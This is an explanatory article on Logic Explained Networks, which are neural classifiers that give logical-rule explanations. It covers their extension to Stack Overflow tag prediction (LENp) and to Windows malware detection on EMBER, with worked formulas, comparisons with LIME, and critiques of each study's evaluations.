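# Pietro Barbiero and the extension of Logic Explained Networks to text classification and malware detection

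## What Logic Explained Networks are and how they reached text and malware

A Logic Explained Network (LEN) is a neural network that explains its predictions with logical rules, written in terms of inputs that a person can read. With most neural networks, even those that classify well, a user can't tell from the weights why a case was classified as it was. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues proposed the design in *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) for medicine, industry and the courts, where a model that gives no reasons may be unacceptable. Early work applied LENs to tabular data and images. Pietro Barbiero, then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, also co-wrote the 2022 extension to text. A largely different group then applied LENs to detecting malware, or harmful software, in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024).

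The text version predicts topic tags for questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One question asks which .NET collection to use for adding several objects at once. (.NET is a Microsoft programming platform, and C# is its best-known language.) The model predicted the tag C#, and Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification*, print the rule that the original LEN procedure gives for it:

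$$\neg\text{C\#} \wedge \text{.NET}$$

In words: the question does not contain "C#" and does contain ".NET". Their improved procedure, LENp, cuts this to ".NET" alone.

Rules about malware have the same shape. Homola, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*, give this one for a malicious Windows file:

$$\text{high-entropy section} \wedge \text{write-execute section} \wedge \text{writes to a file}$$

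The rule came from applying Anchor, a different rule-finding method, to an ordinary neural network, so it illustrates the form but is not the output of a LEN. A high-entropy section is a part of the file whose bytes look random, often because of compression or encryption. A write-execute section is one the program can both alter and run, which lets it change its own code.

Each input to a LEN is a *concept*, a quantity between 0 and 1 with a meaning a person can state, such as the presence of a word in a question or of a digital signature in a file. A *literal* is a concept or its negation in a rule, such as ".NET" or "¬C#". A *local explanation* is a rule for one prediction and joins literals with "and" (∧). A *global explanation* covers a whole class, such as all questions tagged C# or all malicious files, and joins local explanations with "or" (∨).

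Ciravegna and colleagues show the extraction on exclusive or, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose a trained LEN receives the pair (0.2, 0.7) and answers "true". Rounding at 0.5 turns the pair into (0, 1), and the local explanation is $\neg c_1 \wedge c_2$. The pair (0.6, 0.3) rounds to (1, 0) and gives $c_1 \wedge \neg c_2$. Joining the two produces

$$(\neg c_1 \wedge c_2) \vee (c_1 \wedge \neg c_2),$$

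which is exactly the definition of exclusive or. A formula like this can also classify new cases without the network, so researchers can score it like any other classifier.

This is easy with two inputs, but with thousands of words or file properties, each local explanation would contain thousands of literals, and hardly any two cases would share the same explanation. A LEN therefore has to discard most of its inputs before anyone reads a rule from it.

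### How the network chooses its inputs

In *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023) compare several ways of discarding inputs. One, the ψ network, limits every neuron to a few incoming connections (they suggest between two and nine), which makes each neuron readable but hurts classification. Another, the ReLU network, keeps the whole trained network and identifies the relevant inputs separately for each case, which preserves accuracy but reveals less about the model's general behaviour.

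Jain and colleagues used a third variant, the entropy-based LEN. Barbiero, as lead author, presented it with Ciravegna and colleagues in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2022). They introduced a first layer that scores every input separately for each class, so the tag C# can depend on different words from the tag Python.

The score starts from the weights. Let $W^{(i)}_j$ be the weights that connect input $j$ to the first layer for class $i$. The sum of their absolute values is the norm

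$$\gamma^{(i)}_j = \lVert W^{(i)}_j \rVert_1 .$$

A softmax then turns the norms into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\alpha^{(i)}_j = \frac{e^{\gamma^{(i)}_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma^{(i)}_l/\tau}} .$$

The user sets the temperature $\tau$, and a lower value exaggerates the differences between inputs. Finally the network divides every share by the largest one for that class:

$$\tilde\alpha^{(i)}_j = \frac{\alpha^{(i)}_j}{\max_l \alpha^{(i)}_l} .$$

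Jain and colleagues call the result a normalized softmax. The network multiplies each input by its rescaled score, so an input with a score near zero barely affects the prediction. Inputs that score at least 0.5 go into the rules.

Take an invented case with three words, norms of 3, 2.5 and 1, and $\tau = 1$:

| | Norm | Softmax share | Divided by the largest | In the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
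| Word 1 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | yes |
| Word 2 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 | yes |
| Word 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | no |

Softmax shares add up to 1, so without the division at most one word could pass the 0.5 threshold, barring an exact tie, and nearly every rule would have a single literal. With the division, a word passes if its norm is within $\tau \ln 2$, or about $0.69\tau$, of the largest norm. Word 2 passes because its norm is only 0.5 below the largest. At a temperature of 0.5, the permitted gap would shrink to 0.35, and word 2 would no longer pass.

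Nothing so far makes the network prefer a few words to many. That is the job of the entropy penalty. The entropy of the shares for one class is

$$H(\alpha^{(i)}) = -\sum_j \alpha^{(i)}_j \log \alpha^{(i)}_j ,$$

which is zero when one input has the whole share and highest when all inputs count equally. In the example it is 0.88, against a maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Training minimizes the ordinary classification error plus this entropy:

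$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i H(\alpha^{(i)}) .$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how much weight brevity gets relative to accuracy. In the demonstration code from *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), it is 0.00001.

Once training ends, the set of surviving inputs for a class, $A^{(i)}$, is fixed. The local explanation for a case $x$ is then

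$$\varphi^{(i)}(x) = \bigwedge_{j \in A^{(i)}} \ell_j(x),$$

where $\ell_j(x)$ is the concept $x_j$ if its value is above 0.5 and $\neg x_j$ if not. Every local explanation for a class thus mentions the same concepts, and only the negation signs vary. With two surviving words there are at most four possible local explanations.

This explains the odd literal "¬C#" in the Stack Overflow rule. The word "C#" is a strong clue to the tag C#, so it belongs to the surviving set. When a question lacks the word, the procedure has to write "¬C#", as though the word's absence were a reason for the tag. The norm cannot prevent this because it adds up absolute values, which discards the direction in which a word pushes the prediction. LENp repairs the rule afterwards by flipping each literal and checking how the prediction changes.

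### Classifier or surrogate

A LEN can do two different jobs, and the text and malware studies mostly use it for different ones.

As a classifier, the LEN learns from the true labels and makes the predictions itself. As a surrogate, it learns to imitate another model, and its rules serve as an account of that other model. The change in training is small. For class $i$ the classifier minimizes the cross-entropy

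$$-\sum_x \big[\, y_i(x) \log f_i(x) + (1 - y_i(x)) \log (1 - f_i(x)) \,\big],$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the LEN's output and $y_i(x)$ the true label. For a surrogate, the other model's output $g_i(x)$ replaces $y_i(x)$. The other model can be of any type, provided that its inputs and outputs are also things a person can name.

Ciravegna and colleagues recommend using a LEN as the classifier when transparency matters most and some loss of accuracy is tolerable, and as a surrogate when accuracy matters most and an approximate explanation is enough. They also write that the rules of a LEN used as a classifier "will perfectly match the classifier predictions". This is too strong as a general statement, because the network processes graded inputs through several layers while the rule uses only a few rounded inputs, and a short global explanation leaves out many local ones. Jain and colleagues more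 carefully describe the formulas as approximating the network's behaviour.

In the main text-classification experiments, the LEN is a surrogate for a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The LEN may approximate the forest badly, and the rule may then summarize the LEN badly. Jain and colleagues use the LEN as the classifier only in an appendix, to measure the loss in accuracy. In the malware work the LEN is always the classifier, so fidelity there means agreement between a rule and the LEN that produced it. The malware study's fidelity scores and the text study's faithfulness scores therefore measure different relationships and are not directly comparable.

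### Questions as word weights, files as yes/no properties

The text data come from StackSample, a public sample of 10% of Stack Overflow's questions and answers. A question can have several tags. The sample has about 37,000 tags, of which about 15,000 remained after Jain and colleagues kept only the important questions. Explaining all the remaining tags would have taken too much computation, so the comparison of local explanations covers only C#, Java and Python.

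Each question enters the model as a list of TF-IDF weights, one for each word in the vocabulary. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its usual form, the weight of word $t$ in document $d$ is

$$\text{tf}(t,d) \times \log \frac{N}{n_t},$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ counts how often the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. A word found in every question gets a weight of zero, because $\log 1 = 0$. A word found in one question out of a hundred gets about 4.6 per occurrence. Programs commonly rescale each document's weights afterwards, which brings them between 0 and 1, as a LEN requires.

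This makes the concepts readable, but TF-IDF ignores word order, so "convert C# to Java" and "convert Java to C#" give the model identical inputs. The rules lose a little more information because they reduce each weight to present or absent. Jain and colleagues mention 0.5 as an example of a cut-off, but elsewhere they treat the sign of a literal as the presence or absence of the word. These two readings give different results for a word that occurs in the question but has a low weight.

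The malware data come from EMBER, a 2018 dataset that describes 1.1 million Windows program files. The study uses only the 800,000 labelled files, half malicious and half harmless. EMBER's descriptions come from static analysis, which inspects files without running them. They include a file's size, whether it has a digital signature, the names and access rights of its sections, and the system functions it imports.

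Many of these entries are numbers or long lists of function names, which make poor literals. Researchers in Slovakia therefore built an ontology, a structured vocabulary for describing such files, and derived yes/no properties from it. Homola and colleagues describe one such encoding, in which "is_dll" is 1 if the file is a dynamic link library, a file of shared code that other programs load, and "act_lf_execute_file" is 1 if the file can execute another file. Properties like the second condense the imported functions into 139 kinds of action, grouped under 17 headings such as networking. They record what a program can do, which is weaker evidence than what it does when run.

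Every malware concept is already 0 or 1, so rounding the inputs loses no information, unlike rounding TF-IDF weights. Information is lost earlier, when an exact quantity such as a section's entropy is reduced to "high" or "not high".

In *Logically Explainable Malware Detection*, the short version of the study, Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier on 600,000 files and tested it on 200,000, using anywhere from 10 properties to all of them. To compare ways of building global explanations, they used only 25,000 files and at most 25 properties. The evidence on the quality of the malware rules therefore comes from a much smaller problem than the evidence on the network's detection performance.

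### Barbiero's part in the work

Barbiero's largest contribution is to the underlying method. The 2021 paper that set out LENs lists Gabriele Ciravegna, Barbiero and Francesco Giannini as equal contributors. Barbiero was first author of both the entropy-based version and the software library. LENp was later added to that library as part of the text study.

The paper on text classification appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, in December 2022. Its first author is Rishabh Jain of Cambridge, and Barbiero is third of six, between Ciravegna and Giannini.

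Barbiero is not an author of the malware paper, but Giannini is, which makes him the most direct link between the two projects. Peter Anthony of Comenius University in Bratislava is first author of the short version, and his co-authors include Giannini and Marco Gori, another of the original LEN authors. The short version appeared on August 26, 2024, in Barcelona at the Human-Interpretable AI workshop, which was part of the data-mining conference KDD.

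Barbiero helped run that workshop with Ciravegna and Giannini. The call for papers for HI-AI@KDD24 (2024) names all three on the organising committee, and they edited the *Proceedings of the KDD Workshop on Human-Interpretable AI 2024* (2024), published by CEUR Workshop Proceedings. Giannini was therefore both an organiser of the workshop and the paper's corresponding author. The organisers' own account, *Workshop on Human-Interpretable AI* by Ciravegna, Espinoza Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), describes double-blind review, with final decisions left to organisers who had no conflict of interest.

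## Explaining a single prediction

The literal "¬C#" appeared in the explanation for the tag C# because a LEN's importance scores don't show whether a word counts for or against a tag. Jain and colleagues distinguish "good terms", which lead to the prediction, from "bad terms", which count against it. LENp sorts the literals into these two groups and prints only the good terms.

### The flip test

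LENp starts from the rule that the original procedure gives for a question $x$. For each literal in the rule, it copies the question and flips that one word, from absent to present or the reverse. It then runs the model on the copy and compares the two probabilities of the tag:

$$\Delta_j = p(x) - p(x^{(j)}),$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the copy with word $j$ flipped. If $\Delta_j$ is positive, the flip weakened the prediction, so the literal supports it and stays. If $\Delta_j$ is negative, the flip strengthened the prediction and the literal goes.

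With invented probabilities, the .NET question works out like this:

| Version of the question | Probability of the tag C# | $\Delta_j$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | | |
| With "C#" added | 0.97 | −0.17 | drop ¬C# |
| With ".NET" removed | 0.30 | +0.50 | keep .NET |

Only ".NET" remains in the rule after the test. The test takes little compute, since a rule with five literals needs just five extra runs of the model. A negated literal can also remain if adding the missing word would lower the probability. Jain and colleagues see this as an advantage over Anchors, a similar method from 2018 that they say reports only words that are present.

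The test sets no minimum effect, so a word whose removal lowers the probability from 0.800 to 0.799 stays in the rule just as ".NET" does. It is also partly unclear what a flip means for TF-IDF weights. Removing a word sets its weight to zero, but Jain and colleagues don't specify the weight of an added word. A weight of 1 would be far higher than most words have in a real question, and the model might respond oddly.

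### When two words do the same job

Flipping one word at a time can miss redundancy. Suppose a model gives the tag Python a probability of 0.95 if a question contains "pandas" or "numpy" (two popular Python libraries), and 0.10 if it contains neither. If a question contains both, removing either word leaves the probability at 0.95 because the other is still there, so the difference for each word is zero.

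The paper's prose and pseudocode give different answers for this case. In the prose, a literal is bad only if flipping it increases the prediction, so both words stay and the rule is "pandas ∧ numpy". In the pseudocode, a literal is also bad if flipping it leaves the prediction unchanged, so both words are removed and the rule is empty. By the usual convention in logic, an empty "and" is true of every case, so this rule would mean that the model tags every question as Python.

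The prose version is better, though it requires two words when one is enough. The accurate description is "pandas ∨ numpy", but a local explanation can't contain an "or". One remedy would be to test the literals in sequence and leave each discarded word flipped. With "pandas" already removed, removing "numpy" would cut the probability to 0.10, so "numpy" would stay.

Exact ties should be rare in a neural network, because its output usually changes at least slightly when an input changes. But they are common in a random forest, where the output is often a share of votes and many input changes don't alter any vote.

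PyTorch Explain's documentation page, *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs*, lists the selection of good and bad terms as an option called `good_bad_terms`, but doesn't mention ties. The option is off by default, and the tutorial on the package's PyPI page, *PyTorch Explain*, doesn't turn it on. A user who follows the tutorial therefore gets the original explanations, with literals like "¬C#" still in them.

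### How LENp compares with LIME

Jain and colleagues compared LENp with LIME, a widely used method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. On text, it usually makes the copies by deleting random words. It outputs a list of words with positive or negative scores, whereas LENp outputs a rule.

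LENs and LIME both explained the same random forest on the tags C#, Java and Python, with the LENs acting as surrogates. Jain and colleagues ran LIME both with the input values sorted into bands and with the original values. They tuned every method to get the best results possible within 15 minutes of computing.

They measured faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision process, with a score called AUC-MoRF (area under the most-relevant-first perturbation curve). The explanation supplies a ranking of all $D$ inputs by relevance. The evaluation alters the top input, then the second as well, and continues until it has altered all of them, recording the model's prediction at each step. If $y^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ alterations and $f$ is the model, the score is

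$$\frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{k=2}^{D}\frac{f(y^{(k-1)})+f(y^{(k)})}{2}.$$

This score is roughly the average prediction across the steps. A lower score is better, because a prediction that falls sharply early on must have depended on the inputs at the top of the ranking. For a model with four inputs, only one of which matters much, the predictions might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 if the explanation ranks that input first, for a score of 0.08. If it ranks the input third, they might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, for a score of 0.48.

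The second measure, Max-Sensitivity, is the largest change in an explanation $\Phi$ when the input moves by no more than a small distance $r$:

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert .$$

Low scores are better here too, on the view that nearly identical questions should get nearly identical explanations. The results below are averages over 100 questions, with 95% confidence intervals:

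| | AUC-MoRF | Max-Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| LENp | 0.049 ± 0.012 | 0 |
| Original LEN | 0.499 ± 0.028 | 0 |
| LIME, values in bands | 0.441 ± 0.017 | 1.403 ± 0.148 |
| LIME, values as they are | 0.392 ± 0.016 | 1.398 ± 0.047 |

LENp's lead in faithfulness comes from the flip test, since the original LEN, which lacks this test, does worse than both versions of LIME. The C# example suggests why the original LEN does poorly. If "¬C#" ranks near the top and the evaluation alters inputs by flipping them, it soon adds the word "C#" to the question. That raises the tag's probability, which may stay high for much of the curve.

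AUC-MoRF suits LENp unusually well, because explanations score better on it when they put first the inputs whose reversal lowers a prediction, and LENp's flip test keeps literals of exactly this kind. How much this matters depends on which model the flip test runs. The library's function takes a PyTorch network, which would be the LEN, and in that case LENp's good score on the forest is a real finding about a second model. The paper's pseudocode specifies only "model". If that was the forest, the evaluation nearly repeated the selection step.

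The ranking is another weak point. The rule ".NET" puts one word first and leaves thousands of others unordered, but the formula requires every input to be ranked. Jain and colleagues don't explain how they completed the ranking, or whether they ranked LIME's scores by size alone or took the sign into account. Ranking by size would give LIME the same disadvantage as the original LEN, because words that count strongly against the tag would come early. The scores are therefore good evidence that the flip test improves a LEN's explanations, but weaker evidence that LENp is eight or nine times as faithful as LIME.

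The sensitivity scores of zero were almost guaranteed. Jain and colleagues made ten random changes to each question and moved no input by more than 0.02. A LEN trains once, so its set of relevant words is the same for every question. A literal changes only when a word's weight crosses the cut-off, and with a cut-off of 0.5, a shift of 0.02 matters only for weights between 0.48 and 0.52. The zeros also suggest that the experiment used a cut-off like 0.5, because if any weight above zero counted as "present", tiny random increases would have turned absent words into present ones. Jain and colleagues expected the zeros and note that larger changes would alter a LEN's explanations too.

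LIME, by contrast, draws new random copies and fits a new linear model every time. Unless the user fixes the random seed, its scores differ between two runs on the same question, so the figure of 1.4 may include noise unrelated to the altered input. Stability is also useful only if the explanation is correct, since a program that printed ".NET" for every question would also score zero.

### Newer versions of LIME

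Jain and colleagues tested only standard LIME, although more stable versions already existed. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including DLIME (2019), which avoids random sampling, and BayLIME (2021), which fits the linear model with Bayesian statistics. Most of these variants still delete words, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". A classifier trained on natural sentences may respond unreliably to such fragments, and LIME then fits its linear model to those responses.

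LIME-LLM instead has a large language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. It makes 20 copies of each text, half with new words meant to preserve the classifier's label and half with new words meant to change it.

To evaluate LIME-LLM, Mihaila and colleagues used 150 texts in which people had marked the words that justify the label. They measured how well each method ranked the marked words above the others, on a scale where random ordering scores 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on film-review sentiment, 34% above LIME, and 0.598 on spotting ungrammatical sentences, 135% above LIME. The second gain is less impressive than it sounds because LIME's implied score is only about 0.25, well below random ordering, and LIME-LLM's score is not far above random.

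These results can't be compared with LENp's because they measure agreement with human judgement, and a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark. Mihaila and colleagues didn't test LENs, so how LENp would perform against a modern LIME remains unknown.

### Four rules about malicious files

In the malware study, the local explanations describe the detector itself. Anthony and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to comment on four of them:

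| Rule | Expert's remark |
|---|---|
| high-entropy section ∧ ¬DLL ∧ ¬debug information | points to packed malware; typical malware behaviour |
| write-execute section ∧ ¬debug information | malware can use such a section to inject code into itself |
| high-entropy section ∧ ¬signature | also points to packed malware, which usually has no signature |
| high-entropy section ∧ write-execute text section | points to packed (encrypted) code |

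A packed file stores its code compressed or encrypted and restores it only when the file runs, which makes the code hard to inspect beforehand. A Windows program normally keeps its code in the text section.

The expert found all the explanations meaningful and was impressed to get this much insight into a model that could process the whole EMBER dataset. The rules were also more general and abstract than those from concept learning, a slower logic-based method that some of the same researchers had applied to a small part of the data. However, such general rules can also fit harmless programs. Many of these lack debug information, and a small developer may well distribute compressed software without a signature.

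The expert assessed whether the rules make sense as signs of malware, not whether the network relied on them. The negations, which make up four of the nine literals in the table, raise the same problem as "¬C#". Malware usually lacks a signature, but that doesn't establish that the missing signature raised the network's score for a particular file. A flip test could check this by setting the signature property to 1 and seeing whether the probability of malware falls. Anthony and colleagues report no such test.

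The test would be simpler with yes/no properties than with text, because a flipped input can take only one value. But some flips would describe impossible files. For example, a file can't have a writable and executable text section but no write-execute section.

The four rules also mention different concepts, although an entropy-based LEN should use the same ones in every local explanation for a class. The rules probably come from several networks, or from a step that shortened them after extraction. The paper doesn't specify which.

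### From words to larger concepts

Rules about single words work well for tagging programming questions because the name of a technology often determines the tag. They work less well for opinions, where word order matters more. For example, "good, not expensive" and "expensive, not good" use the same words to express opposite opinions. Jain and colleagues left out models that process words in sequence, such as the transformers behind large language models, because a LEN needs concepts as its input. As future work, they proposed extracting concepts from such models or building a LEN out of one.

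Barbiero and Ciravegna pursued a related idea with researchers at the Politecnico di Torino. As De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, point out, a word like "good" is hard to interpret without knowing whether "not" applies to it. They have a large language model read the whole text and judge broader concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food. One version of their system then produces a rule:

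$$\text{good food} \wedge \text{good service} \Rightarrow \text{good restaurant}$$

For each text, small neural networks determine which concepts matter and whether each should be true or false. Unlike a LEN's rule, the resulting rule can omit a concept that is absent from a review and irrelevant to it.

The published version of the work, by De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, concentrates on weighted sums. Its model, LICEM, writes a new equation for each text:

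$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \hat w_j \hat c_j + \hat b\Big),$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the degree to which concept $j$ is present, $\hat w_j$ is its weight in this text, $\hat b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. One example is a review of a drug that works but has side effects. The reviewer adds that "most other medications" cause them too, so LICEM gives the side effects little weight and correctly classifies the review as positive.

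In an invented example with no constant, "effective" is present to degree 0.9 with a weight of 2, and "side effects" is present to degree 0.8. If "side effects" has a weight of −2.5 in every text, the total is −0.2 and the probability of a positive review is 0.45. If its weight for this text is −0.2, the total is 1.64 and the probability is 0.84.

An equation like this looks more like LIME's output than a LEN's, but LIME fits its equation afterwards as an approximation, while LICEM's equation computes the prediction. De Santis and colleagues also report a user study in which LICEM proved more interpretable than an earlier rule-based model by Barbiero. That result partly conflicts with LENp's human survey, in which rules did better for some tasks, and suggests that the logical form matters less than what the terms mean. Parts of LICEM are still opaque. A reader can see that side effects counted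 for little, but a neural network produces that weight and a language model produces the concepts, and no rule explains either step.

Other researchers have kept the rules and changed only the inputs. In *LLM-Based Feature Generation from Text for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Balek (2025) uses a language model to describe texts with a small number of readable features and learns rules from them. On five datasets, these features predicted about as well as the unreadable numerical representations from SciBERT, a language model for scientific text. People judged most of the features relevant to the task.

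## Combining rules into one explanation of a class

A global explanation joins local ones with "or", so a file counts as malicious if it satisfies any of them. The main difficulty is the number of rules. Ten yes/no concepts allow up to 1,024 local explanations, and 25 allow more than 33 million. Ciravegna and colleagues observe that in practice many cases share an explanation. A program can also shorten some formulas without changing their meaning. For example, (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) reduces to "nose". The result can still be far too long to read, and some rarer rules may describe only outliers, so the program has to leave most rules out.

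### Three ways to choose the rules

The original procedure, by Barbiero and colleagues, is greedy. It ranks the local explanations by the number of cases each one covers, then adds them one by one for as long as this improves accuracy on a validation set (labelled cases that the network did not train on). This is fast, but the procedure never removes an explanation it has added.

LENp instead tries every combination of the most frequent local explanations and keeps the most accurate one. Ten rules have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, while twenty have more than a million. Jain and colleagues therefore normally use 3 to 10 rules, which also keeps the formula short.

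The Tailored LEN selects rules by precision, the share of files matching a rule that are malicious. It starts with the network's own precision as the threshold and combines all the local explanations that reach it. It then lowers the threshold in small steps as long as accuracy improves, returns to the starting value, and raises it in the same way. From the best set it found, it keeps only the rules that improve validation accuracy.

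An invented example with 100 malicious and 100 harmless files shows how the results can differ:

| Rule | Malicious files caught | Harmless files caught | Precision | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 67% | 65% |
| B | 25 | 0 | 100% | 62.5% |
| C | 25 | 1 | 96% | 62% |

Rules B and C catch different files, but A catches all of them. Greedy addition starts with A, which covers the most files. Adding either B or C catches nothing new, so the program stops at A, with an accuracy of 65%. LENp tries all eight subsets and picks "B or C" as the best. This formula catches 50 malicious files and wrongly flags one harmless file, so it classifies 149 of the 200 files correctly, or 74.5%.

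The Tailored LEN also finds "B or C" if the network's precision is 90%, because A doesn't reach the threshold. But its pseudocode stops searching in a direction at the first step that brings no gain, even if the step was too small to change which rules qualify. Suppose the network's precision is 60% and the step is 5 points. All three rules qualify at 55%, 60% and 65%, so neither direction brings a gain and the program ends up with A. With a step of 10 points, it would have tried 70%, dropped A and found the better formula.

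The example also depends on overlapping rules. The original LEN's local explanations for a class differ only in their negation signs, so no case can satisfy two of them. Each rule then raises accuracy if it catches more malicious files than harmless ones, regardless of which other rules are included. A greedy program that skips unhelpful rules and continues will therefore find the best combination of its candidates. LENp's search can improve on a greedy one because its flip test removes different literals from different rules, and the shortened rules can overlap.

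*Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* makes two criticisms of the earlier methods. One is that ranking rules by individual accuracy favours broad, imprecise rules and leads to false positives. Rule A, for example, ranks first although a third of the files it flags are harmless.

The other criticism is that LENp becomes intractable when there are very many local explanations, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Jain and colleagues concede this for large numbers of rules, but LENp searches only the few most frequent ones, so it never checks more than about a thousand formulas. If a network produces over a thousand distinct rules, however, the ten most frequent may miss much of the malware. The malware study compares the Tailored LEN with the raw and standard explanations but not with LENp, so it doesn't show whether the Tailored LEN or LENp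 works better on this data.

### Finding a planted word

A global explanation can reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose rule for wolves is "snow ∧ tree", which suggests that the training photos mostly showed wolves in snowy woods.

Jain and colleagues tested this use by misleading a model on purpose. In each run, they planted two meaningless features in the training questions. Each had a 30% chance of appearing in a question tagged C# and a 5% chance of appearing in any other. In the test questions, each appeared 5% of the time whatever the tag, so it carried no information about the tag. To make sure the planting had worked, they also required a gap of 0.03 between the model's validation and test F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of true cases found. A stronger version raised the 30% to 35%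 and the gap to 0.05.

They then checked whether the global explanation revealed the planted features. For comparison they used SP-LIME, which picks a small set of LIME's explanations to represent the whole model. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each method succeeded:

| | Weaker planting | Stronger planting |
|---|---|---|
| LENp | 80% | 95% |
| Original LEN | 10% | 55% |
| SP-LIME, values in bands | 5% | 25% |
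| SP-LIME, values as they are | 0% | 0% |

These gaps are large, even for 20 runs. But LENp also differs from the original LEN in its flip test, so the gaps don't show that the exhaustive search caused the improvement. Jain and colleagues don't report a version with the flip test and greedy addition, which would separate the two effects.

LENp's way of choosing rules probably helped it here. The gap between validation and test scores implies that the validation questions also contained the planted features, so a search for the formula with the best validation accuracy will tend to keep one. That is useful to someone auditing the model, but the same formula would perform worse on clean questions.

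### What people did with the explanations

Jain and colleagues also surveyed 26 students and researchers, of whom 13 had experience in machine learning, 10 in computer science and 3 in neither. The respondents rated LIME's and LENp's local explanations about equally easy to understand, with LIME slightly ahead.

With the global explanations, however, respondents did better using LENp's rules than using SP-LIME. For one task, the researchers had added the word "add" to about half of the C# questions in the training data, so that a classifier wrongly learned to associate it with the C# tag. Respondents had to name the feature that the classifier should ignore. Of the 26 respondents, 22 identified the word with LENp's rules and 16 with SP-LIME. In the other task, they compared two classifiers, one trained on noisier data, and had to pick the one that would generalize better. Nineteen chose correctly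 with the rules and 13 with SP-LIME. Respondents also rated the rules as easier to use for both tasks.

In the second task, 13 out of 26 is what guessing would produce on average. If everyone had guessed, 19 or more would have been right only about 1.4% of the time, so the rules very likely helped. It is less certain that they helped more than SP-LIME. The difference was six people in each task, and Jain and colleagues don't report how many respondents succeeded with one method and failed with the other. Each task also used a single example, and "add" may have been easier to spot in that rule.

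Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, reached a less favourable conclusion about rules. They trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and measured how often several simpler models agreed with it. Depending on how many words the models could use, the results were:

| Surrogate | Form of explanation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
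| Logistic regression | a score for each word | 0.99–1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | a score for each word | 0.86–0.90 |
| Decision tree | rules | 0.76–0.88 |
| BRCG | rules | 0.55–0.63 |

BRCG learns formulas of the same kind as a LEN's global explanation. Its fidelity was only slightly higher than that of random rules, which was about 0.5. Its formulas had only one or two rules of one or two words each, whereas the decision tree had 20 rules that averaged up to eight words.

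The near-perfect score of logistic regression is less surprising given that the classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word, as logistic regression does. Cesarini and colleagues had also trained a random forest, the kind of model that the LENs explained in the Stack Overflow study, but they ran the comparison only on the linear classifier because it was the most accurate. They also didn't test LENs. Their results are a good reason to doubt that a short rule can imitate a model that weighs thousands of words, but they don't show that word scores are more faithful in general.

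Cesarini and colleagues ran a user study with 42 people, and its results partly agree with the Stack Overflow survey. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with and without explanations, and rules sped them up more than word scores did. Cesarini and colleagues treat this speed as a sign of usefulness, although a quick answer can be wrong. Participants trusted word scores more than rules, however. Of the 39 who gave a valid answer, 27 chose the word scores from logistic regression as the most trustworthy explanation, and only 10 chose either kind of rule.

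### Fidelity and length of the malware rules

Anthony and colleagues compared three kinds of global explanation by length and fidelity to the LEN. Raw explanations join the most frequent local ones, Standard explanations come from greedy addition, and Tailored explanations come from the precision threshold. The team reserved a quarter of the 25,000 files for testing.

| Properties | Fidelity: raw | Tailored | standard | Terms: raw | Tailored | standard |
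|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 65 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1,860 | 25 | 20 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 10,110 | 49 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 23,100 | 108 | 21 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 42,175 | 225 | 20 |

The raw explanations are close to lookup tables. Their lengths are exact multiples of the number of properties (65 is 13 × 5, and 42,175 is 1,687 × 25), which suggests that every local explanation mentioned every property and that the network's own selection discarded none. The longest explanation would then contain 1,687 distinct rules, each with 25 terms.

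Fidelity is perfect at the start because five yes/no properties allow only 32 combinations, and the training files probably included nearly all the combinations that occur in the test files. With 25 properties, some test files have combinations that no training file had. None of the joined rules matches such a file, so the formula classifies it as harmless whatever the network predicts.

Tailored explanations keep most of their fidelity as the number of properties grows, while the fidelity of standard explanations falls steadily. At 25 properties, the gap is 11 points. An explanation with a fidelity of 0.84 still disagrees with the network on about 1,000 of the 6,250 test files. By comparison, a formula that labelled every file malicious would have a fidelity of about 0.5 if the network flagged about half the files.

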